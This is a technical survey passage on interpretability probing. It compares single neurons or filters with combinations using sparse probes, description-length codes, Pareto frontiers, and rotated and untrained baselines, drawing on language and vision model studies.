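*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these methods on language models. The table gives held-out F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Each score is an average over models and features, using the best layer for each.

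| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

Gurnee and colleagues emphasise that the methods perform similarly, and recommend the difference in means when speed is important. But small differences between methods matter when comparing one filter with many. Going from one neuron to eight adds 0.058 to the score with the difference in means and 0.088 with L1 weights, about 50% more. L1 picks a worse single neuron but a better set of eight, which makes the features look more distributed. The remedy is to run several methods and keep the set with the best validation score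 at each k.

The "exact search" in this table was approximate. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, then ran exact search on only the top 50, with a limit of one minute per fit. This shortlisting probably excluded noise-cancelling neurons, but it isn't needed for a layer of 256 filters.

### Combinations in early layers, single neurons in middle layers

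Gurnee and colleagues probed seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages. In early layers, they looked for neurons that detect 21 compound terms such as "social security". The probe had to distinguish the full term from either word paired with a different one, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly.

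On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security", but the sum of three did almost perfectly, because their false alarms rarely coincided. The narrow test would have suggested a local encoding. The same could happen with images. A filter that separates dogs from cats perfectly may also fire on rope, and the researcher will only find out if the negative images include rope.

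In middle layers, some single neurons seemed to detect only one feature, such as French text, Go code or US patent documents. Setting a French-detecting neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed its error on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons only "seemingly" dedicated, because proving that a neuron is dedicated would require ruling out every rare thing it might also respond to. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire on code comments. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were rare among the randomly chosen negative examples.

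A high score at k = 1 therefore shows that one neuron is enough to detect the concept in that dataset, but the neuron may also respond to other things. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) looked for neurons that respond to only one diagnosis, in a network that makes predictions from tables of hospital records. For each neuron, they calculated how unusually strong its link to each diagnosis was, and what share of the total belonged to a single diagnosis. The highest share was 0.73, so they found no grandmother cells. Sparse probes found worse candidates than a direct search over all pairs of neurons and diagnoses, probably because a probe trained on one diagnosis is not penalized for using neurons that also respond to others.

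Not every feature had a sparse encoding. For false statements, accuracy kept rising until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this probe detected signs of an unexpected sentence ending rather than falsehood. A probe that needs very many units may be combining weak clues to something other than the intended concept.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

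A curve over k depends on the order in which filters are added and on the classifier applied to them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that a study can go badly wrong when it changes both at once. They compared a linear probe, which ranks neurons by weight, with a Gaussian probe, which ranks them by greedy search, and added a third ranking by difference in means. They used each ranking forwards and backwards, along with a random order, and tried all seven orders with both classifiers. The tests spanned 156 settings, covering nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers of a multilingual BERT.

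In almost half of the settings, the good rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as hoped. In the others, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. The winner was sometimes the Gaussian probe and sometimes the linear probe. Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would have made the winner appear to have found better neurons.

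The Gaussian probe succeeded partly by memorising, since its selectivity on Hewitt and Liang's control task was lower than the linear probe's on large enough sets of neurons. But when given only a few neurons, the linear probe scored higher with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own, though its own ranking was better for larger sets.

For filters, this means using the same type of classifier at every k and comparing rankings under that classifier. It also helps to test the lowest-ranked filters. If they do nearly as well as the highest-ranked ones, either the information is widespread or the images are easy to tell apart without it.

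The probe also has to be refitted at each k. Dalvi and colleagues tested probes with and without refitting on part-of-speech tags, using a translation network of about 2,000 neurons. With all the neurons, the probe was 93.5% accurate on English. When they set all but the top 10% to zero, accuracy was 69.8% with the old weights and 89.1% after refitting. When they kept only the bottom 10%, refitting raised accuracy from 15.8% to 80.6%. The refitted probes show that a tenth of the neurons is enough for most of the accuracy, and that even the lowest-ranked neurons hold a good deal of information. Without refitting, the tags seem to depend on many neurons. The 80.6% is less impressive than it looks, because always giving each word its most common tag is 91.6% accurate.

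Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-weighted neurons made up 25% of a tag's total weight. The count was about two for names of months and several dozen for nouns. Because weights do not reliably show where a concept is encoded, these counts are weaker evidence than a curve of scores.

### One fit for every subset

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, designed the Gaussian probe to reduce the computation needed for greedy search. They worked with representations of 768 numbers, and estimated that choosing 50 of them greedily would otherwise take about 38,400 fits for each grammatical property, whereas their probe needs only one fit.

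It describes the activations for each label v with a multivariate normal distribution, which has a list of averages μᵥ and a table of covariances Σᵥ. To use only a subset C of the units, the researcher keeps the entries for those units and deletes the rest. The remaining numbers are exactly the distribution for C, so there is nothing to refit. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

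p(v | a_C) ∝ p(v) · N(a_C; μᵥ,C, Σᵥ,C)

Here a_C is the list of activations in C, p(v) is the label's frequency, and N is the normal density.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages. About 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions captured most of the information about a typical grammatical property, compared with about 10 for fastText. Two BERT dimensions largely separated English past tense from present.

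The weakness is the assumption of normality. Adding a dimension that doesn't fit it can lower the estimate of information, although the true information never falls when dimensions are added. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate from any subset tried up to that point. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports the same drops and attributes them to the normal distribution fitting worse as dimensions were added.

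The Gaussian assumption probably fits filters worse. Many convolutional networks set negative activations to zero, so a filter for a rare pattern is at or near zero on most images and high on a few, which is far from a bell curve. The Gaussian probe is also more flexible than a linear one. For a yes-or-no concept on 256 filters, it has 66,304 fitted numbers, compared with 257 for a linear probe. Even on one filter, it can use two thresholds instead of one. Linear probes on a few filters take little time to fit, so a vision researcher can usually refit one for each subset instead of using the Gaussian probe.

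### Sparse probes on learned features

Some researchers apply sparse probes to the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead of to neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or more. They hope that each feature matches one concept, so that a probe on a few features would be accurate and robust.

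Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their sparse probes used the 16 or 128 features with the largest mean differences, and were compared with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, they picked the method with the best validation score for each task, once with the sparse probes among the options and once without, and then compared the test scores. Adding the sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score when data were plentiful and balanced, and gave no consistent gain when data were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, the sparse probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression on average when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts.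 They beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the tasks.

Probes with more features scored higher, so these dictionaries did not reduce most concepts to a few features. A single feature could also score well for the wrong reason. One feature separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and in that dataset AI text was more likely to end with a full stop. Limiting a probe to one feature makes such a shortcut easier to spot but does not prevent it.

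Even a perfect score from one such feature would not show that a concept is local in the sense used here, because the autoencoder calculates each feature from all the neurons in the layer. A probe with k = 1 can therefore still use a weighted combination of hundreds of neurons.

Work on vision models has begun only recently. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests dictionaries for vision models using either one or five features per category, on images of objects, scenes, foods, textures and facial expressions. Comparing two feature counts can show whether more features help, but not where the gain stops. The study selects features using 50 training images per category, which is few for a search through a large dictionary.

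Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured how scores changed with k, using the units themselves, for 100 ImageNet classes in the image transformer DeiT-III. In early layers of a version with some extra training, the best unit had a held-out AUROC of 0.782 and the best eight reached 0.884. In late layers, scores reached 0.963. A probe limited to eight units has little flexibility, so the early-layer gain is better evidence of distributed encoding than a gain from a whole layer would be. Zhang also found that removing up to 70% of the network's weights did not spread class information over more units.

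In the last layer, Zhang measured how well each of the 50 units that mattered most to each class separated that class from the rest. Two extra passes through the training images alone lowered the average from 0.853 to 0.773. Researchers who compare filter counts between networks should therefore give them the same training history, or they may mistake the effect of extra training for a difference in design.

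### Two curves with the same ends

The table shows invented accuracies for two concepts in a layer of 256 filters. Each concept appears in half of the images, and each probe has the best possible filters and weights.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 70 | 82 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| "Wood" | 70 | 71 | 72 | 76 | 84 | 95 | 95 |

A researcher who reported only the scores for the best filter and the full combination would find a 25-point gain for both concepts and conclude that both are distributed.

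For "dog", the other 253 filters add nothing, so the gain does not depend on having hundreds of weights. A researcher can inspect the three filters one by one. In this example, all three respond to dogs and their noise partly cancels, so together they score higher than the 82% that averaging three equally good filters with independent noise would give. "Dog" is therefore distributed over a small group of filters.

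However, noise removal can produce almost the same curve. If one filter responds to dogs and two others each cancel a different source of its noise, the scores can be 70, 76 and 95 at k = 1, 2 and 3. Redrawing the curve with filters added in order of mean difference can help distinguish the two cases. Filters that respond to dogs come early, so the curve still levels off at k = 3. Filters that only cancel noise come late because they have no mean difference, so the curve stays near 70 for much longer. Duplicate filters also make the curve rise more slowly in this order, so the researcher should check for highly correlated filters first.

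Neither order prevents the probe from using filters that respond to context. The three filters might respond to dogs, leads and grass, and all three would have large mean differences if most of the dogs in the images were out for a walk. With only three filters, a person can at least recognise the problem by looking at what each one responds to.

The curve for "wood" supports an encoding spread over many filters. One filter is 70% accurate alone, 99 others are 56% accurate, all with independent noise, and the remaining 156 are useless. No small group comes close to the score of the full set. But a filter that is right 56% of the time might respond faintly to wood, or to kitchens or the colour brown. Checking 99 such filters by hand is slow, and the probe could be combining weak clues, like the probe for false statements. The shape of the curve makes a pure union, in which each filter detects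 a different kind of wood, unlikely. If 100 filters each detected one equally common kind perfectly, every added filter would raise accuracy by half a point, and the curve would climb in a straight line from just above 50%.

These curves also assume unlimited images. With 100 training images, chance variation of about 5 points hides the difference between the 56% filters and the useless ones. The measured curve for "wood" would then flatten or fall after a few filters, and the concept would look far less distributed than it is. With 10,000 images, the variation is half a point and the weak filters are easy to distinguish from the useless ones. A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the whole search on half of the training images. If the curve levels off at a smaller k, the number of images is limiting how many useful filters the search finds, and the true number may be higher.

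## Charging a probe for its complexity

A curve of held-out scores over k shows how much accuracy extra filters add, but not how much accuracy would justify 99 more filters. *Description length* makes accuracy and extra filters comparable by measuring both in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same images and the same frozen network, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If half of the images show dogs, 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits without a probe.

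If Alice and Bob share a probe, the message gets shorter. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so when the probe is 90% confident, the label takes 0.15 bits if the prediction is right and 3.3 bits if it is wrong. But Bob has no labels to fit a probe on, so Alice has to send the probe too. A more flexible probe usually saves bits on the labels but takes more bits to send. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best probe is the one with the shortest total message.

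### Two ways to convey a probe

With the *online code*, Alice never sends any weights. She sends a first block of labels as they are. She and Bob then fit the same probe on that block, with the same settings and random seed, so they end up with identical weights. She uses this probe to send the second block, they refit on both blocks, and so on. If the blocks end at images t₁, t₂, …, t_S, a balanced yes-or-no concept takes

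L = t₁ − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe fitted on the first tᵢ images. After the first block, the probe predicts every label before training on it, so the online code adds up held-out losses at growing training sizes. The table gives invented losses for 1,000 images.

| Images used for fitting | Labels sent | One filter, bits per label | All filters, bits per label |
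|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Total bits | | 655 | 788 |

The combination predicts the last block better than the single filter, so its ordinary held-out score would be higher. But its code is 133 bits longer because it overfitted the small early blocks and assigned high probability to wrong labels. For a fair comparison, Alice and Bob should also choose the single filter again at each step, so that its code length includes the bits added by selection.

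The *variational code* transmits the weights, but only approximately. The sender and receiver first agree on a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then fits a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. A weight takes many bits if its range is much narrower than the prior or far from the prior's centre, and almost none if its range stays close to the prior. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels.

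### Similar accuracy, very different code lengths

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) applied both codes to ELMo. They used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, which gives each word a random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 values each. Each cell gives the real task first and the control second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
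|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 0, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. But the random tags took 64% more bits with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. The probe could learn them, but only with more data or a larger model. Variational training also removes unneeded hidden values. It left 33 and 49 in the probe's two layers for real tags, and 214 and 137 for random ones.

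Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe sizes. In layer 0, eight of them had higher accuracy on the control task, but the real task had the shorter code for all ten. A smaller probe could have a longer code. In a probe with one hidden layer, reducing the layer's width from 1,000 values to 50 lengthened the online code for the control task's random tags from 275 to 438 kilobits, because the narrow probe could not store the tags.

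The two codes may agree less well for images. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used whole networks to compress the labels of handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, and the online code was far shorter than the variational one. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the difference. The online code is the safer choice for images, and it only requires refitting an ordinary probe several times.

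Subtracting the final probe's training loss from the online code length estimates the description length of the probe itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, on average and under certain conditions, this difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. But the main condition tends to fail for models that underfit, as a single filter usually does, so total code lengths are a better basis for comparing single filters with combinations.

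### Counting the bits for one, eight and 256 filters

A simpler code for a linear probe uses ½ log₂ N bits for each fitted number, where N is the number of labels. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* explains that the standard error of an estimate shrinks as 1/√N, so any digits beyond that precision are noise, and writing a number to that precision takes log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N bits.

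With 1,000 balanced labels, each weight or bias therefore takes 4.98 bits. Bob also has to know which filters the probe uses. Identifying one of 256 filters takes 8 bits, and identifying a set of eight takes 48.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of such sets. Suppose a search over the layer finds the best single filter and a good set of eight, with the losses below.

| Probe | Bits per label | Labels | Fitted numbers | Naming the filters | Total bits |
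|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.60 | 600 | 10 | 8 | 618 |
| Eight filters | 0.47 | 470 | 45 | 48.5 | 563 |
| All 256 filters | 0.45 | 450 | 1,281 | 0 | 1,731 |
| No probe | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Eight filters give the shortest message, 55 bits shorter than the message for one filter. The full combination has the lowest loss, but its message is longer than the uncoded labels. Even a perfect fit would not make the message shorter than the labels, because the combination's weights alone take 1,281 bits.

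With 100,000 labels and the same losses, each fitted number takes 8.3 bits. The code takes 60,025 bits with one filter, 47,123 with eight and 47,134 with all 256. The last two are nearly equal because, compared with 1,000 labels, the weights take two-thirds more bits to describe, while the number of bits saved on the labels is a hundred times larger. At a million labels, the full combination gives the shortest code by more than 17,000 bits. Below about 560 labels, one filter would give the shortest. The layer is the same throughout, so the shortest code shows how many filters are worth describing for a given amount of data, not how many encode the concept.

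In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found such a reversal in real data when they compared features for recognising handwritten digits. With 60 labels, features from a network trained to reconstruct the digits gave a shorter code than features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With 31,936 labels, the classifier's features gave a code less than half as long as the reconstruction network's.

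Their remedy is to fix a target loss and add up only the loss above it until the probe reaches the target. Once there is enough data for the probe to reach the target, the sum no longer depends on dataset size, but it does depend on the target chosen. The single filter in the example would never reach a target of 0.5 bits per label, but it might well reach a target of 0.65 before the combination does.

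The probe can also change as the data grow. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, ran an online code with many probes side by side, from linear ones to networks with seven hidden layers, and gave more weight to those currently predicting best. They tested vision networks on 19 image datasets this way. They did not include single filters, but a version with one, eight and all 256 filters would show how many images it takes before each larger set is worth using.

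Both codes need some adjustments for images. They use probabilities, so they cannot score IoU, and the single filter needs a fitted weight and bias instead of a hard threshold. If only 5% of the images show dogs, the baseline for 1,000 labels is about 286 bits instead of 1,000, because Alice can save bits using the class frequencies alone. With pixel labels, all positions from one image belong in the same block, because otherwise the probe can train on part of a dog and then predict the rest. Neighbouring positions are also not independent, so using the number of positions as N makes extra filters look more worthwhile than they are.

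### When the charge is too high

The charge of ½ log₂ N is an approximation that applies when there are many labels and few fitted parameters. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) lists its conditions, including a fixed number of parameters and independent data that the model describes correctly. The count should include only as many parameters as the data can determine, which may be fewer than the number of weights. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*, add that counting parameters is not justified when features are strongly correlated, as near-duplicate filters are.

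In the example, 1,281 bits is clearly too many for the full combination's weights. By Cover's count, a probe with 257 adjustable values can produce about 2^817 labelings of 1,000 images in general position. If the probe fitted every label, Alice could number these labelings and send the correct one's number in about 817 bits instead of sending the weights.

The overcharge is even larger for a strongly regularized probe. Weight decay works like a normal prior centred on zero, and stronger decay means a narrower prior. If the prior has standard deviation τ and fitting leaves a weight with mean m and standard deviation s, the variational code charges

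log₂(τ/s) + (s² + m² − τ²) / (2τ² ln 2)

bits for it. When 1,000 labels narrow the range to s = τ/√1000 around m = τ, this gives the usual 4.98 bits. When the prior is so narrow that the data only halve the range, with m = τ/2, it gives 0.64 bits. All 257 numbers then take 164 bits instead of 1,281. If the probe still averaged 0.45 bits per label, its total would be 614, slightly less than for one filter.

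In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) found that linear probes of language models need such restraint. They scored probes by Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior and is closely related to description length. When they gave each weight its own penalty, a whole group of weights shrank to nearly zero in the best probes for English parts of speech. The same method could find a small set of filters without fixing k beforehand.

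### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A researcher can also report accuracy and complexity separately instead of combining them into one score. Pimentel, who had earlier argued for always using the most accurate probe, did this with Saphra and other colleagues in *Pareto Probing* (2020). They trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. They compared whole frontiers, summarising each by the area beneath it.

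Three measures of a probe's complexity are the nuclear norm of its weight matrix, which measures the overall size of the weights, the rank of that matrix, and the probe's accuracy on its own training data after the labels are shuffled. The third also works for probes of different types. For a single yes-or-no concept, the rank is always 1 and the nuclear norm is the length of the weight vector, √(Σ wⱼ²), so the number of filters and the accuracy on shuffled labels are more useful measures.

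Pimentel and colleagues warn against looking only at the simple end of the plot. They compared BERT with a *one-hot* code, which gives each word its own unit and contains nothing about grammar or context. When they allowed only very simple probes, the one-hot code predicted parts of speech better than BERT did. A look-up table of words was already 86% accurate in English. On the harder task of predicting a sentence's grammatical structure, BERT's frontier covered an area of 0.57, compared with 0.32 for the one-hot code. Judging image layers only by their best single filter carries the same risk, because a layer with one crude fur filter could look better than a layer that represents dogs accurately with eight filters.

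A frontier shows how much added complexity each gain in accuracy requires, and a researcher can compare that with the frontier for another concept, another layer or a control task. A researcher cannot use it to choose between one filter and many within a layer, because both are on the frontier when the single filter is the simplest probe and the combination is the most accurate.

### The choice of prior

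Immer and colleagues object that Pareto results depend on the measure of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues raise a similar objection to description length, since a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple. Both objections are correct, and the choice of measure or prior can reverse a comparison between filters and combinations. If a layer has duplicate filters, for example, counting filters favours a probe that uses only one of them, while a norm penalty favours spreading the weight over all of them. The norm stays the same if the researcher rotates the layer's axes, so it does not favour single filters over combinations.

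Fitting the prior to the data does not remove the problem. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that Alice must then also send the prior's settings, which requires a prior over priors. The online code has no explicit prior, but *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm. The starting weights, weight decay and number of training steps all favour some probes over others.

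A reader can still check how far a result depends on the prior. With 1,000 labels, the seven extra filters shorten the encoding of the labels by 130 bits and take 75 bits to describe, or about 11 bits each. A prior that assigned 19 bits to each would reverse the result, and someone could reasonably defend such a prior. With 100,000 labels, the same filters save 13,000 bits, so a prior would have to assign more than 1,850 bits to each to favour the single filter. Eight filters and all 256 are nearly tied, so almost any change to the prior could put either one ahead.

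If an online code, a count of filters and variational codes with several priors all favour eight filters over one, the probe's flexibility probably does not explain the higher score. Agreement between two variational codes with similar priors would be much weaker evidence. Even agreement across all these measures does not show what the seven extra filters respond to, because filters that respond to context also shorten the message.

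## Rotated, untrained and random baselines

A researcher can also keep the same probe and change its input activations. A combination of units might beat the best single unit by just as much after a rotation makes each "unit" an arbitrary mixture of the original ones, or in a network that has never been trained. If so, the gap is weak evidence about how the network learned to encode the concept.

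### Turning the axes

A rotated basis holds the same activations, expressed along randomly turned axes. If a is the list of activations and Q is a rotation matrix, the rotated list is r = Qa, and each entry of r is a weighted sum of all the old units. With two units and a turn of 45 degrees,

r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

A linear probe loses nothing. If it used only a₁ before, it can now give r₁ a weight of 0.71 and r₂ a weight of −0.71, and the sum is a₁ again. In general, the weights w become Qw, and

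(Qw)·(Qa) = w·a

because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. For the same reason, the sum of the squared weights does not change. A linear probe with no penalty, or with an L2 penalty (one on squared weights), therefore makes the same predictions and gets the same score in every rotated basis. Its capacity is exactly the same too. The best single unit has no such guarantee, so its score in rotated bases shows what to expect if the network's own units had no special role.

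In the constructed example below, a layer has 256 units with independent noise of variance 1, and the concept appears in half of the images. Along the best direction, images with the concept lie 3 standard deviations from the others. The rows differ only in how many units share that shift.

| Units that carry the concept | Best unit | Best rotated unit | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93% | 61% | 93% |
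| Four, equally | 77% | 61% | 93% |
| All 256, equally | 54% | 61% | 93% |

The rotated score is the same in each row because a random rotation turns any direction into a random one. A typical rotated unit picks up a sixteenth of the shift, and the best of 256 about a fifth. In the last row, the shift is spread evenly across the units, so the best unit scores below the best rotated unit, which gets more than an even share by chance.

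### Probes that rotation changes

The equality fails for a probe with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights. For a detector that puts a weight of 1 on a single unit, that sum is 1. After a random rotation of 256 units, the same detector needs small weights on nearly all the new units, and their absolute values add up to about 13. The penalty is then about thirteen times as large for the same predictions, so the probe's score usually falls, as does the best single unit's. Rotation can also greatly change the scores of a probe limited to k units. Only the score with all units has to stay the same.

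Net2Vec's segmentation probe fails for another reason: it receives only a map of where each filter exceeds its own threshold, and thresholding after a rotation preserves different information than thresholding before it. Suppose filter A fires strongly on a dog. Each rotated filter contains about a sixteenth of that response, which may be too small to put the dog's location in any filter's top 0.5% of positions. If so, every map is blank where the dog is, and no weights can recover it. Fitting the combination on raw activations, which a fair comparison requires anyway, avoids this problem.

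Averaging each activation map gives the same result before or after a rotation, but taking its maximum, as Agrawal and colleagues did, does not. A filter with activations ten times larger than the rest would dominate every rotated unit, so the researcher should rescale the filters to equal variance before rotating. Rescaling again afterwards would change the L2 penalty, and a probe on all the filters would no longer be guaranteed the same score before and after rotation. The single-unit probe should be able to treat either side of its threshold as positive, because a rotated unit's activation may fall when the concept is present.

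### What rotation did to AlexNet

Bau and colleagues used rotation to test an earlier claim that individual units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. If that were true, a rotation would change which concepts the units detect but not how many. They applied a rotation drawn uniformly at random to the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on the Places205 scene collection, then scored the new units as they had scored the old ones. The number of *unique detectors*, meaning the different concepts that at least one unit detects with an IoU above 0.04, fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

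In the longer account of the method, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the Places365 network, which started with more. To check that later layers can use a rotated representation, they also froze the convolutional layers of the Places365 network, rotated their output, and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

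For most of the five concepts tested, the best original unit had a higher IoU than the best unit from a rotated basis, and the images that activated it most strongly matched the concept better. The exceptions included heads, for which the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent, though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. A few top images can therefore make a combination of units look like a better detector than it is.

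Zhou and colleagues call the rotated units linear combinations, but did not fit them to the concepts. Their result is compatible with Net2Vec, in which fitted combinations usually beat single units. Together, the results suggest that conv5's units detect concepts much better than random combinations do, and that fitted combinations are often better still.

The 80% figure could also exaggerate the change, because it is based on a count of concepts that score above a cut-off. If rotation lowered a concept's best IoU from 0.05 to 0.03, the concept would drop out of the count. The average fall in each concept's best score would be more informative, and a researcher needs it anyway to judge the gap for a particular concept.

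AlexNet's result does not apply to every network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. When they removed the ReLU, the function that sets negative activations to zero, from the output of each block, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function there, rotation increased the number. An activation function acts on each unit separately, which favors aligning features with individual units. The two networks without one at the block output had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their best single units are a weak baseline for combinations.

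The number of detectors also depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's activations, than in one trained without it, although the network with batch normalisation classified scenes slightly better (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suspect that this step helps the network rotate its axes during training.

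### How much of the score belongs to the units

Suppose the best unit for a concept has an accuracy of 0.80, the best rotated unit averages 0.62 over many rotations, and the full combination reaches 0.90. The usual comparison reports only that the combination beats the unit by 0.10. Measured from the rotated baseline, the combination gains 0.28, and the best unit achieves 0.18 of that by itself:

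(0.80 − 0.62) / (0.90 − 0.62) = 0.64

So the unit basis accounts for about two-thirds of what the combination gains over an arbitrary basis. This ratio is only an illustration, and there is no agreed value above which a concept counts as local. In the constructed layer above, the ratio is 1 when one unit carries the concept, 0.5 when four do, and −0.2 when all 256 share it equally.

The ratio has the same ambiguities as the gap. Nine spare copies of a dog unit, each with its own noise, would score 69% individually and 93% together in that layer, giving a ratio of 0.25. The ratio would be the same whether one called the nine units spare copies or a distributed code. It is also unstable when the combination barely beats the rotated baseline, because a small error in either score then changes the ratio greatly. Reporting all three scores, with the spread over rotations, is safer.

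### Networks that have learned nothing

Rotation keeps everything the network has learned. An *untrained baseline* removes it by fitting the same probes to the activations of the same architecture with random weights. Scores can still be well above chance, because these activations retain much information about the input. For example, a random filter that happens to respond to blue will help detect sky.

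Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how large this effect can be in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. The probes had to decide whether a Python word had its programming function, as when "for" starts a loop, or appeared in a comment, a string, a name or another role. They were tested on code structures absent from their training data. The table gives median accuracies over the Python constructs tested.

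| Network | What the probe read | Constructs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Residual stream, which carries information between layers | 164 | 0.653 |
| Untrained | Hidden units within a layer | 31 | 0.802 |
| Trained, first saved version | Residual stream | 164 | 0.998 |
| Trained, final version | Residual stream | 164 | 0.999 |

The two untrained medians come from different parts of the model and different sets of constructs, so they do not show that hidden units are generally easier to read. But both are far above the 0.50 that the probes scored with shuffled labels, so a researcher who used only shuffled labels as a baseline would have attributed everything above 0.50 to training.

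Near-perfect scores also hide differences. The first saved version had trained on about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) and the final one on 2 trillion, yet probe scores are almost the same for both. To see whether the neurons had changed, Wilam switched off the 5% that responded most strongly to each construct. At positions where grammar fixes the next token, this increased the model's prediction error more than switching off random neurons did. The median difference was 0.06 nats (a unit of information) in the first version and 0.40 nats in the final one. Probe accuracy had therefore reached its ceiling before these neurons developed most of their effect on the model's output.

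The same ceiling can make the difference between one filter and many look small. If the best filter classifies 97% of images correctly and the combination 99.5%, the gap is only 2.5 points, though the combination makes a sixth as many mistakes. Harder negative images, such as wolves for a dog detector, would spread the scores out.

For a vision network, the researcher should score both the best filter and the combination before and after training, with several sets of random weights. Suppose the best filter scores 60% before training and 80% after, while the combination scores 78% before and 95% after. The combination's lead was 18 points before training and 15 points after, so it is no evidence that training spread the concept over more filters. The untrained encoding may still be distributed in the sense used here, because a probe can read the concept well only from several random filters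 together, but the network didn't learn that encoding.

A probe's score on an untrained network depends on the network's activations as well as the probe's capacity. Becker and colleagues found that a linear probe can memorise random labels from a trained transformer but not from an untrained one, so a low score on untrained activations does not rule out memorisation on trained ones. Rotation is a better baseline in this respect because it leaves the images' relative positions in activation space unchanged.

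### Random dictionaries

Some studies compare single units with single features from a sparse autoencoder, the learned dictionary described earlier. Its *encoder* computes each feature from the layer's activations, and its *decoder* gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions to rebuild those activations. A feature may detect a concept better than any unit does because the autoencoder has found a direction that the network uses, or because the dictionary is large enough to contain some good detectors whatever it has learned.

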